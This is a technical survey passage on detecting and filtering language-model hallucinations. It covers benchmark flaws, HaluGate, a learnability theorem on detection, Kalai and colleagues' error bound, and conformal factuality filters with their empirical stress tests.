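Disagreement among human annotators limits how closely any detector can match their labels. FaithBench's annotators first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement in the first round was as low as 0 in some cases. After discussion, it reached 0.75 for "unwanted" against "consistent" (no hallucination), but only 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category. Most of the annotators were specialists, so more training would probably not remove the disagreement.

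The datasets behind the FaithLens comparison had similar problems. An earlier review had found 9.1% of the examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled, so Si and colleagues used a cleaned version. With 6.6% of labels wrong, a perfect detector would score about 93%, and a detector could score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels.

*Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that a label for a whole summary doesn't reliably match its individual sentences. For the paper, an annotator checked 492 sentences without seeing the existing labels. Qwen3-32B's labels differed from the annotator's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and those of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B differed on up to 29%. These rates are more relevant than whole-summary scores for filters that delete single sentences.

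### Shallow cues

A detector can score well without checking whether the text is accurate. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) studied ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses a model's activations. On RAGTruth answers from a Llama 2 model, its AUROC was about 73%, compared with 71% for a rule that flags every text written from structured data and passes everything else.

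The rule works because 86% of the texts the model wrote from structured data contained a hallucination, compared with about half of its other answers. A detector can therefore get most of the score just by recognising the type of task, which a simple probe could do perfectly from the activations. Within each task, where this cue doesn't help, ReDeEP's AUROC was between 40% and 64%.

HaluEval, another popular test, has a different cue that gives away the wrong answers. Its developers asked ChatGPT to write plausible wrong answers, and these tend to share more words with the source than the correct answers do. Faujdar and Kadvani therefore treated more overlap as a sign of error. On short answers, a plain count of shared word sequences reached an AUROC of 81.7%, slightly above the entailment model's 79.5%. This method would make no sense as a filter outside this dataset, because it would reject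 answers for using the source's words.

### Unfamiliar kinds of text

Cues like these help explain why detectors often do badly on new material. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a classifier that reached an F1 of 91.5% on HaluEval but 52% on biomedical claims. Dubanowska and colleagues trained simple probes on RAGTruth and tested them on another question-answering dataset, where they did little better than chance.

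Huang and Lane found the same pattern in taggers. LettuceDetect had a token-level F1 of 83.3% on questions with a supplied source, a task it was trained on, but only 19.8% on biographies. GPT-5-mini scored between 40% and 60% on all six tasks. A trained detector is often the better choice for text like its training data, but a prompted judge is safer when the kind of text isn't known in advance.

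A detector's accuracy can vary widely even between tasks in the same dataset. In *MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant that groups can run on their own computers, a small MiniCheck model checks answers claim by claim. Its AUROC was 95.0% on RAGTruth's question answering task but 70.8% and 72.3% on the other two tasks. The developers rely on it only for question answering, which is sensible, although they tested it on just 120 responses in total.

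Detectors do sometimes work on errors from sources they weren't trained on. For the detectors in *HalluPeer*, the F1 for spotting faulty reviews fell by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the planted errors came from language models other than the one used in training. The 20 real errors that the Qwen detector caught came from a different conference than its training reviews. But the text was still peer reviews, and the planted errors followed the same list of types as in training.

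Detector accuracy seems to depend less on who made the errors than on the kind of text, though one study of peer reviews isn't enough to establish this. *Mycelium* (2026) argues more broadly that how a benchmark is built limits what its scores can show about other text. For example, the evidence for the grounding probes comes mostly from one benchmark of English answers from 2023. Anyone who wants to use a detector in a hospital or a law firm needs labelled errors from that setting.

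### HaluGate: three models in a row

Each kind of detector has its own weaknesses, so one approach is to combine them. HaluGate, which vLLM introduced in December 2025, runs three small classifiers in sequence. It is meant for systems where the language model calls a tool, such as a database, and it checks the model's answer against the tool's result.

HaluGate's first classifier reads only the user's prompt and decides whether the answer will need a fact check. If it won't, as with a request for a poem, HaluGate skips the remaining steps. This classifier was right on 96.4% of its validation examples and takes about 12 milliseconds. The second classifier, a tagger like LettuceDetect, flags tokens that score above an adjustable threshold, 0.8 by default. The third, an entailment model, compares each flagged passage with the source. If the source supports the passage, HaluGate drops the flag.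 Otherwise, it marks the passage as contradicting the source or unsupported by it.

In vLLM's example, a tool returns that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the language model answers that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. The tagger flags "1950" and "500 meters", and the entailment model labels both as contradictions. The operator chooses whether HaluGate blocks the answer, adds a warning to it, puts a warning in the metadata sent with it, or just keeps a record.

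The tagger has a token-level F1 of 59%. According to vLLM, it misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and about a third of its flags are wrong. The entailment model can remove some of those wrong flags, but it can't recover missed hallucinations because it only checks passages the tagger has flagged. The full system therefore catches little more than half of the hallucinations at best, and fewer if the entailment model removes some correct flags. vLLM gives no F1 for the three models together.

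This order makes sense if false alarms are the main worry. To catch more errors, an operator could lower the tagger's threshold and leave more of the sorting to the entailment model. The checks add only 76 to 162 milliseconds to an answer, so the last step could use a slower, better model. But when the language model answers from memory, HaluGate has no tool result to compare against and can only mark the answer as unverified.

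## A theorem on which examples a detector must learn from

Most trained detectors in the previous sections learned from both correct and wrong text. People supplied the wrong text by labelling real errors or by writing programs to plant artificial ones. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a detector could learn from true statements alone. They proved that in an idealised setting it usually can't, but that it always can if it also has labelled errors. However, the task in the proof differs from a filter's work more than the title suggests.

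### The detection game

The theorem starts with a list of every possible statement. The true statements form a set $K$, and everything outside $K$ counts as a hallucination. The detector isn't given $K$, but it has a possibly infinite list of candidate sets $L_1, L_2, \dots$, one of which is $K$. Karbasi and colleagues describe the candidates as different "worlds", each with its own facts.

The generator is a set $G$, the statements it can output. At each step the detector receives one more true statement and can test a finite number of statements for membership in $G$. It then guesses whether $G \subseteq K$, meaning that everything the generator can output is true. An opponent picks $K$, $G$ and the order of the examples. The opponent may repeat examples, but every true statement must eventually appear. The detector succeeds if, whatever the opponent picks, there is a step after which all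 the detector's guesses are right.

Suppose a machine prints numbered tickets, starting from 1, and either stops at some number or goes on forever. Statement $n$ is "the machine will print ticket $n$". The candidates for $K$ are $\{1\}$, $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,2,3\}$ and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. A generator outputs every statement, and the detector has received statements 1 to 5 as examples. Both $\{1,2,3,4,5\}$ and the set of all positive whole numbers fit these examples. The generator's statements are all true if the machine never stops, but statement 6 is false if it stops at 5.

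Waiting for more examples doesn't help. The opponent can repeat statement 1 until the detector guesses that the generator hallucinates, which it must eventually do because there might be only one ticket. The opponent then repeats statement 2 until the detector makes the same guess again, then statement 3, and so on. If at some point the detector never makes that guess again, the opponent keeps repeating the current statement, and the detector stays wrong forever. Otherwise the opponent works through all the numbers, so the generator was right and the detector has made the wrong guess infinitely many times.

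### Gold and Angluin

E. Mark Gold studied a similar game in 1967. A learner receives sentences from an unknown language and has to settle on that language from a list of candidates, each a set of sentences. As *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts, Gold showed that correct examples are not enough if the candidates include every finite set and at least one infinite set. If the learner also receives examples labeled as incorrect, it can guess the infinite set until a counterexample turns up, and then only the finite sets remain.

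In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when correct examples are enough. Each candidate must contain a finite group of sentences, called a tell-tale, such that no smaller candidate inside it contains the whole group. Once the tell-tale has appeared, the learner can guess that candidate without risk of choosing one that is too large. In the ticket example, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite group of numbers has a largest member $n$, so it fits inside the smaller candidate $\{1, \dots, n\}$.

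Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection is possible for exactly the collections that a learner can identify. If a learner can identify $K$, the detector uses the learner's current guess in place of $K$ and searches the list of statements for one that is in $G$ but not in the guess. Conversely, a learner can use a working detector to identify $K$. The learner first discards candidates that lack one of the examples. This eventually removes every candidate that lacks a true statement, leaving $K$ and sets that contain $K$ plus some falsehoods. The learner then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a generator's output. The detector eventually flags the sets with falsehoods, and the first candidate on the list to pass both tests is $K$.

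Few collections meet Angluin's condition, so detection from true statements alone is typically impossible. According to *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), even the regular languages fail it, and these are just the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. (The example that Karbasi and colleagues use, the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, actually meets the condition. The smallest number in the examples eventually identifies the set.)

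### What labelled errors add

In the second version of the game, every statement eventually appears with a label, true or false. Detection is then possible for every countable collection. The detector keeps a list of the statements labelled false and checks whether the generator can output any of them. If it can, the detector guesses that the generator hallucinates, and otherwise that it doesn't.

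This detector doesn't use the true examples or the candidate sets, and it doesn't generalise from one error to another. It reports hallucination only once the experts have labelled as false a statement that the generator can produce. If the generator's first labelled error is the billionth item, the detector will have given a billion wrong guesses by then, which still counts as success under the theorem. A single true statement mislabelled as false can also make it report hallucination in a faultless generator forever, and real datasets contain wrong labels. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs, whether it can cope with wrong labels, and whether it could detect that the share of hallucinations exceeds some limit.

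### How much of this applies to a real filter

The theorem is about auditing a whole generator to decide whether it ever outputs something false. For general-purpose language models the answer is already known, since they all sometimes do. A filter has to judge individual statements, which is easy in this framework even without labelled errors. It can reject each statement until that statement appears among the true examples, and accept it from then on. This rule is eventually right about any given statement, but it is useless in practice because it rejects every true statement it hasn't yet received. Eventual success can therefore be impossible for one task and trivial for a closely related one, and an operator can't learn the catch rate or the false-rejection rate from either result.

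Real detectors also have information that the game leaves out. If the detector were given an upper limit of 500 tickets on the roll, it could treat the highest number so far as the last one and would eventually be right. If it were given a maintenance log with the stopping point, it could answer correctly before the first ticket.

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that labelled errors are "fundamentally necessary" for detection to succeed, and that this helps explain why training on human feedback works. The first claim is too strong for practical detectors, because semantic entropy doesn't learn from labelled errors and still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Karpowicz (2025) similarly argues in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* that the theorem doesn't stop a model's internal signals from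 predicting errors on average.

Collecting labelled errors is still good advice, but the theorem assumes that every false statement eventually gets a label. Artificial errors such as FactCC's swaps fall well short of that. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another, and targeting specific, clearly defined kinds of hallucination instead of all kinds at once. Labelled errors are more likely to cover a narrow category well.

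### The bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*

The first section gave the version of Kalai and colleagues' bound without prompts. The full theorem covers a generator that replies to prompts. For each prompt $c$, let $\mathcal{V}_c$ be the valid replies and $\mathcal{E}_c$ the plausible wrong ones. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training text, which contains no errors, and $\hat{p}$ the distribution the generator has learned. Then for any such $p$ and any $\hat{p}$,

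$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})| ,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of prompt–reply pairs with $\hat{p}(r \mid c) > 1/\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|$. As before, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the misclassification rate on the half-valid test mix, now with the pairs in $\mathcal{A}$ counted as valid.

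The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. The first is a wrong reply in $\mathcal{A}$. The generator gives it at least twice the probability it has in the test mix, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The second is a valid reply outside $\mathcal{A}$. A well-calibrated generator gives the replies outside $\mathcal{A}$ about as much total probability as the training text does. The valid ones are few and each has a low probability, so most of that total must go to errors.

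A generator with no information about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates the same probability. No date exceeds the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It is right on the random errors and wrong on the valid examples, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. The valid replies are the right date and "I don't know", and $\delta$ is 0, so the bound is $1 - 2/364 = 99.5\%$. The actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

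The bound does not constrain a generator that always replies "I don't know", because this reply makes $\delta$ large. If the training text always gives the date, the reply has probability 1 under the generator and 0 in the training text, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound drops below zero.

The formula doesn't cover a separate filter, because $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ measures the generator's own probabilities. A filter could therefore classify the whole test mix correctly while its generator scores no better than guessing, though the bound doesn't guarantee that such a filter exists. The test mix is also easier than a filter's real work, because its errors are random, whereas a filter has to catch the errors its generator is likely to write.

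Kalai and colleagues describe generating valid text as harder than judging it, but in Karbasi and colleagues' framework, detection is harder than generation. Karbasi and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that a generator can always learn to produce new true statements from true examples alone. The two results are compatible because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can stick to a narrow range of safe statements, while Kalai and colleagues' generator has to match the whole training distribution. Whether checking is easier than writing therefore depends on what the generator and the checker each have to do and what examples they learn from.

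### Objections to the bound

The 2025 paper's proof is short and starts by setting a threshold on a generator's probabilities, which turns the generator into a classifier. *Paper close reading*, a forum post about the paper's abstract and introduction, raises the concern that the result is trivial because this works for any generator. But the calibration step yields a nontrivial prediction that links errors to rare facts.

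The post also questions whether the theory mixes up different errors, such as facts that nobody could predict and mistakes by whoever grades the model during training. The full paper separates unpredictable facts from errors due to a poor model, but its bound has no term for a grader's mistakes. This gap is serious for filters, because a filter is a kind of grader. The post's author also asked newer models the paper's birthday question. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both said they didn't know, while DeepSeek's default model made up a date three times. These answers don't contradict the bound, since all three models had training beyond the first stage.

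Another objection, raised in *Innovation* (2026), is that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 bound avoids this problem because it allows $\mathcal{E}$ to contain only false statements.

### When a filter can know more than its generator

A filter's simplest advantage over its generator is access to a source that contains the answer. The bound does not explain why models make up references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, suggests that neural networks may store titles poorly and that a database would be more reliable. A filter that looks up each reference in a database can therefore catch errors that its generator makes despite having had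 the right information.

A filter also has the advantage that it can train on labelled examples of the generator's actual mistakes, whereas the generator first learns from text without labels for what is false. This advantage may not last, because developers can also use those mistakes to train the generator further.

A filter's task can also be easier. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, partly because it processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. A one-line program that counts letters would catch this error every time. Checking whether a source supports a statement can likewise be easier than checking whether the statement is true. Karpowicz proves that a program can decide whether an answer goes beyond what a given body of evidence implies, but only under demanding conditions.

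A filter can help even when it has no more information than the generator. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer 4,326 short factual questions twice, then asked each model whether its two answers agreed. The system released the first answer if they did and declined otherwise. The numbers of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Per 100 questions | Right, no filter | Right, filtered | Wrong, no filter | Wrong, filtered |
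|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

This filter uses no source and no labelled errors. It works because a model that is guessing a birthday often gives a different date the second time, so the check can detect the guess without having the correct date. It can't catch an error that the model repeats, and a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong.

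All four models also lost some right answers. Most leaderboards give no credit for declining, so this filter would lower a model's score on them even when it removes four errors for each right answer lost, as it did for GPT-5. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring discourages developers from using such methods. When they told the models how much credit a refusal would earn, and scored them that way, the filtered versions did better at every setting. With a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four models scored below zero without the filter, so they would have done better by declining every question.

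Any filter that reads only the question and the answer will be unable to detect some errors. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model replies about mobile phones. The reply may be true and well supported, and nothing in the text shows that it answers the wrong question.

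## Conformal filtering: deleting claims to meet a stated error rate

An operator who sets HaluGate's threshold to 0.8 can't tell from that number how many errors will get through. With conformal filtering, the operator instead chooses an acceptable error rate, say 10%, and the method uses labelled examples to find a threshold that meets it. The filter then deletes every claim that scores below that threshold and releases the rest.

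Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted the method from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that attaches error guarantees to any model's predictions. The guarantee is a theorem that holds for any detector, but a bad detector makes the filter delete more, sometimes everything. Most later work therefore examines how much text is left and what happens when the theorem's assumptions fail.

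### Setting the threshold

1. The generator answers $n$ calibration questions, which should resemble the questions it will get in use. A language model splits each answer into claims.
2. A detector scores every claim, with higher scores for claims that are more likely to be true.
3. People label every claim as true or false. For each answer, the operator finds the lowest threshold that would leave only true claims. If the filter keeps claims that score above the threshold, this "safe threshold" is the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim.
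4. The operator sorts the $n$ safe thresholds from lowest to highest and takes number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. The filter splits and scores each new answer, deletes the claims that don't score above this threshold, and has a language model merge the others into readable text.

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for the splitting, scoring and merging. In their best practical scoring method, GPT-4 answers the same question five more times, and a claim scores higher if more of those answers support it. This method doesn't need a source to check the claims against.

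The theorem requires the calibration answers and the new answer to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This is true if they are all random draws from the same pool. The new answer's own safe threshold is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the $k$-th smallest calibration value is $k/(n+1)$, so

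$$P(\text{every released claim is true}) \;\geq\; \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \;\geq\; 1-\alpha .$$

### An example with nine answers

Suppose nine calibration answers have safe thresholds of 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.88. A new answer has five claims, which score 0.95, 0.83, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.35.

| Acceptable error rate | Calibration value used | Threshold | Claims kept |
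|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5th smallest | 0.45 | 4 of 5 |
| 20% | 8th smallest | 0.71 | 3 of 5 |
| 10% | 9th smallest | 0.88 | 1 of 5 |
| 5% | 10th smallest | none exists | 0 of 5 |

For a 20% error rate, $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the filter uses the eighth-smallest value as its threshold. For 5%, $10 \times 0.95 = 9.5$, which rounds up to 10. There are only nine values, so the threshold becomes infinite and the filter deletes every claim in any new answer.

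A threshold exists only if $n \geq 1/\alpha - 1$, so a 5% error rate requires at least 19 calibration answers and a 1% rate requires at least 99. With exactly 19 answers, the 5% threshold is the highest safe threshold in the set. One false claim with a very high score, or one true claim mislabelled as false, would determine how much the filter deletes from every future answer.

### What the guarantee covers

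The error rate is an average over questions. A filter could leave only true claims in every answer about films and in 60% of answers about medicine, and still meet an 80% target if the questions were split evenly between the two topics. A reader therefore can't take 80% as the chance that a particular answer is right.

It is also an average over calibration sets, whereas an operator usually collects one set and keeps the resulting threshold. In the example with nine answers, consider a threshold that would leave only true claims in 70% of future answers. The chance that at least eight of nine calibration answers have safe thresholds below it is

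$$9 \times 0.7^8 \times 0.3 + 0.7^9 \approx 0.20 .$$

So about one in five operators who aimed for 80% would get a threshold that achieves less than 70%. Calibrating on more answers makes such a shortfall less likely. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers at a time, and their results still had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

A bigger problem is that empty answers count as correct, since they contain no false claims. Let $N$ be the share of answers that still have some content after filtering, and $r$ the share of those with at least one false claim. The guarantee limits only the product:

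$$N \times r \leq \alpha .$$

The reader cares about $r$, the share of non-empty answers that still contain a false claim. It can be as high as $\alpha/N$, where $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $N$ is the share of answers that the filter leaves non-empty. If the filter empties 90% of answers, a 5% target allows half of the remaining answers to contain a false claim.

The guarantee also assumes that merging the claims back into prose neither adds nor removes anything. A language model does the merging, so that assumption can fail. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list of claims next to the merged text.

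### First results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets, covering biographies, Google searches and mathematics problems. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowdworkers' earlier labels.

Without filtering, 25% to 30% of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. The filter raised this share to about 80% while keeping about half of the claims. On the search questions, the share of fully correct answers rose from 78% to 93% when the filter removed about a quarter of the claims. On the mathematics problems, the filter achieved a similar gain by removing only about a tenth of the claims.

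They also split each dataset in half 1,000 times, calibrated on one half and tested on the other, and found that the error rates closely followed the targets. This is a useful check on the software, but it doesn't measure how good the detector is. Random halves of one dataset are exchangeable by construction, so even random scores would meet the target. The better measure of the detector is how much text is left after filtering.

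The filter removed about half the claims from most biographies rather than deleting the hard answers entirely. It cut the date of birth and a sentence about award nominations from a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. It deleted every claim from a biography of the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the user got a suggestion to try a search engine.

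In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add $i^5$, $i^{-25}$ and $i^{45}$. It wrote the second term as $i$ instead of $-i$. The filter removed that step and the wrong total, leaving two correct terms, so the reader still had to work out the missing one.

Deleting claims works less well when later steps depend on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) revisits the assumption that an answer is factual if each of its claims is factual on its own. In a proof, a true step may make no sense once the step before it is deleted.

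### Some subjects get a worse filter

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, showed that the average error rate can hide large differences between groups. They filtered thousands of biographies and grouped them by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. When they used a single threshold for all the biographies, the error rate varied with page views.

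Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, measured the same effect across eight subjects, with a target of 80%. For answers by Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, the original method left only true claims in 88% of answers about movies but 65% of those about artworks. For Mistral 7B, the rate ranged from 73% on landmarks to 86% on inventions. The average was close to 80% for both models, as the theorem guarantees.

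Their remedy is to train a small neural network to predict from the question how strict the threshold should be. They train it on one part of the calibration data and use a second part to set the final threshold, which preserves the guarantee on average. With this method, Gemma's answers reached 81% for artworks and 80% for movies. The average distance from the target fell from 6.5 points to 0.9.

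The adaptive filter mostly moved deletions from one subject to another. For Mistral, both versions removed about 82% of the correct claims, although the target was only 80%. The average answer kept fewer than four claims, out of what seem to have been more than 20. The length of the answers probably explains some of the loss, because a longer answer has more chances to contain a false claim with a high score, and a single such claim sets the answer's safe threshold.

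Cherian and colleagues let the threshold depend on chosen features of the question, such as its topic. The guarantee then holds separately for each group the operator defines in advance. Without strong assumptions about the data, it can't hold for every individual question unless the filter releases almost nothing.

In the biographies, this meant keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. The error rate became fairer, but people who asked about obscure subjects got less text, as they do from systems that decline to answer.

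### Keeping more of the answer

Cherian and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of deletions. They collected several thousand medical questions, had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer them, and checked each claim against a reference answer. The filter kept 24% of the claims on average when it used Mohri and Hashimoto's score and a stated error rate of 10%.

The first improvement was to combine four existing scores and search for the weights that would keep the most claims. Changing the weights also changes the threshold, so the search accounted for how the threshold responds. The combined score kept 39% of the claims at the same error rate.

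The second improvement was to vary the guarantee by question. Their system estimates the strongest guarantee it can give while keeping at least 70% of the claims, and reports that guarantee with the answer. In one example, about how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering at a fixed 90% guarantee deletes nearly the whole answer, but filtering at 63% keeps almost all of it.

The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated, so about 70% of the answers labelled 70% contained no unsupported claims. Labelling answers this way is more honest than leaving them unlabelled, but an answer labelled 63% still has a 37% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, so at that level the system does more to warn readers about errors than to remove them.

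Biographies were harder because the scores were less accurate at predicting which claims were true. To keep 80% of the claims and still give a meaningful guarantee, Cherian and colleagues had to allow up to three false claims per biography. Few readers would accept that many errors in a biography of a living person.

In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that a guarantee that varies by question is unsuitable for medicine or law, where users need a fixed one. They also criticise the original method for basing each answer's safe threshold on its highest-scoring false claim, which makes calibration very sensitive to one bad score.

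One conformal filter sorts the claims from most to least likely to be true, then multiplies their estimated probabilities until the product falls below a threshold. Suppose four claims have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.60. The running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.87 and 0.52, so a threshold of 0.85 keeps the first three claims. If the claims were independent and the estimates exact, the product would be the probability that every released claim is true. Neither condition quite holds, and calibration corrects for this.

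Noh and colleagues average the estimates of several language models and calibrate each group of questions separately. They report keeping substantially more claims than both earlier methods at a fixed error rate. A group with few calibration examples still gets a stricter threshold, which deletes more of its claims.

### The Wisconsin stress tests

Most of these tests drew calibration and test answers from the same pool. In March 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested what happens when the two come from different pools. Their paper, *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the generator receives documents to base its answer on. They always supplied a reference with enough information to answer, so an empty output could not be blamed on a failed search.

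The three datasets were larger versions of the 2024 ones. The biography set had 601 people and their Wikipedia pages. The mathematics set had about 1,000 competition problems, with background knowledge written by GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the reference. The third set had 1,000 Google searches, each with a passage from Wikipedia.

They compared two families of detectors. The first was small entailment models, which checked each claim against the whole reference or against each of its sentences in turn. The second was language models with 135 million to 120 billion parameters, prompted to give each claim a confidence rating.

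Asking a language model for a number worked better than asking for a yes or no, and combining several ratings also helped. Asking it to reason first or highlight its evidence did not reliably help. Larger models were often no better. For example, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did about as well as the one with 32 billion.

#### Measuring what is left

Chen and colleagues added measures that count an empty answer as a failure. The non-empty rate is the share of answers that keep at least one claim. Sufficient correctness is the share of answers that still contain enough correct information to answer the question. If a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and the filter leaves only "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", the output is true and non-empty but insufficient. Another version of sufficient correctness includes only answers that were sufficient before filtering,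 which separates failures caused by the filter from those caused by the generator.

When the target error rate was low, all the detectors kept few of the true claims, and many outputs were empty or useless. The usual measure didn't reflect this because it counted empty outputs as correct.

On biographies, an entailment model given the whole reference matched or beat the language models. Chen and colleagues report a more than hundredfold reduction in computation, but their own estimates for processing 2,000 tokens imply a smaller, still large factor of about 29 compared with the language model gpt-oss-20b. The larger figure may include repeated ratings, since five ratings per claim would bring the factor to almost 150. On mathematics, the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty, so the small detectors cannot always fully replace them.

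All of these figures depend on the accuracy of the labels. GPT-5-nano labeled the claims as true or false, and on a sample of 200 it agreed with two graduate students 77% of the time. The students agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the model was about as reliable as a person. But a 95% guarantee based on these labels means only that 95% of answers contain no claim GPT-5-nano would mark as false.

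#### Calibrating on another model's answers

Labelling claims is expensive, so an operator may want to reuse someone else's calibration data. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of calibrating filters for small open models, one using the 50 hand-labelled GPT-4 examples per dataset from 2024 and the other using 50 of each model's own answers.

The filter often missed its target error rate on GPT-4's answers, especially when the target was strict, and it missed by the most on mathematics. With some entailment models as detectors, the filter still met the target on Qwen3-4B's answers, but it deleted many more true claims. It missed the target on a Llama model's answers with the same detectors. The team concluded that calibration data has to come from the same generator and detector that will be used.

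This is hard to ensure with hosted models, which can change without notice, as Claude Opus 4.7 apparently did between Kim and colleagues' citation tests. A conformal threshold calibrated before such a change would lose its guarantee, and the operator might not notice without labelling new answers.

#### Adding plausible false claims

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones. GPT-5-nano rewrote each of these claims into a plausible error, judged whether it might have made that error itself, and tried again if not.

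The share of answers without false claims dropped sharply as the number of planted errors grew. On mathematics problems, it fell quickly even when only 10% of the claims were replaced, probably because a small change to a number is hard to detect. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the planted errors made the test answers different from the calibration answers. The experiment is harsh because it makes errors both more common and more convincing, but either can happen in real use, for example when users start asking about a new subject.

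One fix is to plant errors in the calibration answers as well. When 25% of the test claims were replaced with errors, calibration answers with 10% planted errors were not enough to meet the target. Calibration answers with 25% planted errors met it, but the stricter threshold left many more answers with no claims. The detectors could not distinguish the planted errors from true claims, so the filter could remove the errors only by removing true claims too. An operator would also have to guess the share of errors in advance.

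### Answers that need several searches

Some questions require more than one search because the first result determines what to look for next. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested conformal filtering in September on a system that ran up to three searches per question before writing an answer. They used 60 questions from each of three datasets, with 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and repeated the split 100 times.

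At a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of the answers counted as fully supported. This is in line with the formula's prediction of $30/31 = 96.8\%$, since with 30 calibration answers the rule uses the highest of their safe thresholds. But only 10% to 51% of the answers still had any content, and the filter kept just 4% to 31% of the claims.

The worst case was GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. At the 95% target, 96.4% of answers were fully supported if empty answers are counted as supported. Only 9.7% of answers had any content, and on average 71.7% of those were fully supported. Raising the target from 80% to 95% had cut the share of answers with content from 65% to 10%, but the share of those answers that were fully supported rose only from 70.3% to 71.7%. On TriviaQA, the same change raised that share from 80.7% to 95.1%.

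The detector is a likely cause. It compares the meaning of each claim with the retrieved passages and gives more weight to passages that resemble the question. A claim that names the right person but gives the wrong date can resemble a passage nearly as much as the true claim does. If false claims get some of the highest scores, a stricter threshold removes true claims along with false ones.

In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (October 2026), Rehman and Yeh repeated the experiment with a system that decides whether to search again. They used a newer generator, GPT-6 Luna, alongside Llama 3.1 8B. At the 95% target, 17% to 60% of answers had content, and 89% to 96% of those were fully supported.

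The table shows what the targets mean for 100 of the Google searches that GPT-6 Luna answered. The filtered counts are approximate because they are products of published averages.

| Target | Empty answers | Every remaining claim supported | Some claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| 80% | 21 | 62 | 17 |
| 90% | 49 | 43 | 8 |
| 95% | 83 | 15 | 2 |

The 80% target is a good tradeoff here because it halves the number of answers with an unsupported claim and leaves nearly as many fully supported ones as before, although these may be shorter. Raising the target from 80% to 95% removes another 15 flawed answers but also 47 fully supported ones, so it is worthwhile only if a flawed answer does more than about three times as much harm as a fully supported one does good.

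## Correction models: rewriting the flagged passages

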